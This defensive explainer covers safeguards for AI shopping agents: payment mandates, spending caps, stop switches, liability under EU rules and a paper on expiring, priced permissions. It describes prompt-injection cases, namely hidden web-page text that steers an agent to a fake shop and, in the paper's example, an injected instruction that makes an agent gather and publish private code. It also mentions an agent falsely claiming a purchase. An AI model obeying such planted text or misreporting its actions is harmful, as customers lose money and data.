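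Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with support from dozens of payment and technology companies, to try to record whether a customer wanted a particular item. A token can't show this. The protocol uses *mandates*, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that makes any alteration detectable.

If the customer is present, the original version works like this:

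1. She asks her agent for running shoes under €120.
2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop signs a cart that fixes the item, the price and the delivery terms.
3. She looks at the cart and signs it on her own device. This creates a *cart mandate*.
4. A separate *payment mandate* tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and that she was there.

A customer who will be absent signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets for up to €150 in total, from one named seller, before Friday. The agent can then buy them when they go on sale at three in the morning. A shop that isn't sure whether its offer fits her instructions can ask her to confirm. The payment mandate records that she was absent, so the bank can treat the payment as riskier.

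When the customer is present, she can approve the purchase herself. Otherwise, the agent acts on an intent mandate that she authorised in advance, which protects her only as well as she wrote it. For example, a mandate for "two tickets near the front, up to €150" leaves the agent to decide what "near" means.

The moderator of American Banker's panel asked who is at fault if an agent claims to have bought a plane ticket that doesn't exist. The mandates would help answer that, because there would be no cart signed by the airline. They would help less if the agent bought a real ticket for the wrong weekend and its instructions hadn't mentioned a date.

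They are also a weak defence against a web page whose hidden instructions steer the agent to a dishonest shop. A customer who is present may notice the unfamiliar name in the cart, but if she is absent and her mandate doesn't name a seller, a payment to that shop can satisfy every condition she signed.

### Limits on the agent's money

Something else therefore has to limit how much an agent can lose. Robinhood, an American broker, already offers agent accounts with limits of this kind. According to American Banker, these accounts keep the agent's money apart from the customer's other funds, let the customer set hard spending limits and have a one-tap button that shuts the agent off. These controls apply least privilege to money and resemble the limits that brokers put on their own trading programs.

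Each kind of limit leaves a different gap:

| Limit | What it does | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Keeps the agent away from savings and wages | Loss of everything in that account |
| Cap per payment or per week | Restricts how fast money can leave | Small losses that continue for months |
| List of approved shops | Blocks payments to strangers | The wrong goods from an approved shop |
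| Expiry date | Ends the permission when the task should be finished | Misuse before that date |
| Stop switch | Blocks the next payment | Payments the agent has already made |

Suppose a customer lets her agent spend €200 a week but requires it to ask before any single payment above €50. In an ordinary week it makes ten purchases totalling €172. Six cost less than €10 each and come to €40, three cost €18, €22 and €30, and a pair of shoes costs €62. The agent asks only about the shoes, so she gets one prompt instead of ten.

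Answering those nine prompts would have taken her only 72 seconds a week, at eight seconds each, which is roughly the pace in Yan's experiment. The larger benefit is that the agent doesn't have to wait for those nine approvals while she is asleep, driving or in a meeting. She is also more likely to read a prompt if she gets one a week instead of ten.

Suppose a customer lets an AI agent spend up to €200 a week and must approve any payment over €50. The approval rule doesn't reduce the most she can lose in a week, because someone who takes control of the agent can make four payments of exactly €50 without triggering a prompt. If the cap resets at midnight on Sunday, the thief can take €200 just before midnight and another €200 just after. A cap that covers any seven consecutive days prevents this.

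How much she loses in the end depends on how long it takes her to notice. If she checks her statement after 30 days:

| Limits in place | Most she can lose without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Approval above €50, and no cap | The whole balance, €50 at a time |
| Approval above €50, and €200 in any seven days | €1,000 |
| The same, but she sees an alert and presses the stop switch on the second day | €200 |
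| The same cap, in a separate account that holds €200 and that she tops up by hand | €200, unless she tops it up |

A weekly cap limits how much a customer can lose each week, while a separate account limits the total loss. The separate account is better for customers who rarely check their statements, who are probably the majority.

The €50 threshold needs a reason too. If delay and wrongly rejected purchases cost nothing, the inequality from the start reduces to *p* × *d* × *L* > *w*, so a review is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds

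*L* = *w* / (*p* × *d*)

If a customer values her time at €20 an hour, the eight seconds she spends on an approval are worth 4.4 cents. If one purchase in 500 is wrong and she catches 60% of those, the agent should ask her about purchases above about €37. If one in 100 is wrong, that threshold falls to about €7. But if each prompt takes a minute of her time because she has to stop what she is doing, the threshold for the more accurate agent rises to almost €280. A €50 limit is therefore reasonable, but so are some very different limits. The threshold could start low and rise as the customer learns how often the agent is wrong.

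When an agent decides whether to ask for approval, the risk of a wrong purchase should count for less if the customer can return it. In the EU, customers can send back most goods they buy online within 14 days, so an unwanted pair of shoes may cost only the postage. A customer who transfers money to a criminal may lose the full amount. It would make sense for the agent to ask before sending €30 to a stranger's bank account, but not before placing a €90 order with the customer's usual supermarket.

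### Who should be able to stop a payment, and who pays

Companies that build shopping agents want people to handle only the exceptions, because nobody can give proper attention to every small decision. Evidence that users of coding agents catch few problems supports this, but people may take more care with their own money than with a shell command.

Banks are more cautious, partly because they don't know who will pay for mistakes. Ward expects consumer agents to need the same sort of limited, logged permissions that companies' treasury software already has. He doesn't think banks will "just let the agents rip". Athinathan wants banks to send all agent payments through one controlled point until regulators set rules.

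Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". The rule is clear, but it gives Robinhood less reason to make its agent accounts safe, since customers pay for the failures. If banks instead had to refund every purchase that a customer regretted, customers could let their agents gamble, keep the winnings and have the bank cover the losses.

In Europe, a payment company could not simply copy Robinhood's clause, because consumers have a legal right to a refund for unauthorised payments. The Paypers reports that under the new regulation, the company must refund the customer by the end of the next business day unless it has good grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The dispute would then be about whether the customer authorised the payment.

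Liability seems clear in some cases. If a thief spends a stolen token, the customer has approved nothing and her bank should cover the loss. If her agent buys something in the wrong colour but stays within the limits she signed, she has probably authorised the payment and will have to return the goods. If the agent spends €300 because the bank failed to enforce a €200 cap, the bank appears responsible for the extra €100.

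The case of a tricked agent is much harder. A payment that a fraudster "initiates or changes" will count as unauthorised under the new rules, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent buy from a fake shop, a court could reasonably decide either that the fraudster initiated the payment or that the customer's own agent did so within her limits. The customer can't see the hidden text and the bank can't see what the agent read, so the company that built the agent may be in the best position to prevent the loss. Ward expects "a new set of accidents" to produce the rules.

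Unlike banks and software companies, consumers want to be able to stop a payment regardless of who is liable for it. In Yan's experiment, most of the rules people wrote in advance were "ask me". This suggests that many would not choose exceptions-only approval at first, although the experiment was a simulation with unfamiliar software, and people may relax after a few months of correct purchases.

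The new EU regulation requires payment companies to offer spending limits and blocking features, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. But a block can only stop payments that haven't yet gone through, and an instant transfer has usually gone through by the time the customer reads the alert.

A short waiting period would make the stop button more useful. The agent could announce a purchase and complete it after 30 minutes unless the customer objects. This would put her on the loop, with time to act. The delay would hardly matter for dishwasher tablets, but she would often miss out on concert tickets. The agent could skip the wait for purchases she has marked as urgent, as long as it can't mark them itself.

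### Permissions that expire and get more expensive

A customer who raises a limit for one purchase may leave it raised, as Citigroup did with one of its trading controls. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes permissions that shrink back automatically. The idea builds on a 2004 proposal for American intelligence staff, who would have spent more tokens for riskier access.

The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most it can receive without a policy change, and the organisation sets a *ceiling*, a list of permission combinations it may never hold. Within these limits, the agent borrows additional permissions, and each minute it holds them uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

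The price has three parts:

- **Power.** In the paper's coding example, permission to read costs 1 unit a minute, to write costs 3, and to change settings costs 9.
- **Closeness to the ceiling.** The ceiling forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send or change things outside. With one of the three, the price is multiplied by 1.5, and with two, by 3. No budget can buy the third.
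- **Repetition.** Each recent request makes the next one more expensive. The effect halves every 30 minutes.

Permissions also expire. A read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and a write permission at most 20, and both end early if the budget runs out. The agent sees the prices before it chooses an action, so it has a reason to pick the less powerful option and to give up permissions it no longer needs.

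In the worked example, an agent has to repair a piece of software. It reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, and then returns both read and write access, at a cost of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240.

Later, a hidden instruction makes the agent try to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private folder after another, and by the eighth request, repetition alone has almost tripled the price. Its remaining budget doesn't cover the ninth. The owner receives a single message about 22 requested folders, instead of 22 separate prompts that she might approve by habit. When the budget runs out, the agent loses the eight folders it had borrowed. The ceiling prevents it from publishing them, while the prices only limit how much private code it can hold and for how long.

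Nobody has tested whether this works in practice. The numbers come from a short simulation with settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea, and they say it should not count as an empirical result. The main uncertainty is whether agents respond to prices. An agent may ignore them, or spend so little that it fails to finish the task. The researchers suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents with a written instruction to prefer narrow permissions, agents that see prices without enforcement, and agents with an enforced budget. If the written instruction worked as well as the budget, most of the pricing system would be unnecessary.

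The example concerns code and would need some changes to work for payments. A shopping agent might use little of its permission budget to buy from a listed shop and much more to add a new one. If a malicious page made it request 20 unfamiliar shops in ten minutes, the increasing deductions would stop it and alert the customer. But an attacker could use up the budget on purpose, leaving the agent unable to buy the concert tickets.

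A budget measured in minutes of permission is a poor fit for payments, because an agent that holds payment permission for five seconds can send €200 as easily as one that holds it for an hour. The researchers accept that their budget limits exposure and not harm, and they recommend banning any action that can't be undone or requiring separate approval for it. For a payment agent, that means keeping the cap in euros and asking the customer before any transfer she couldn't get back.
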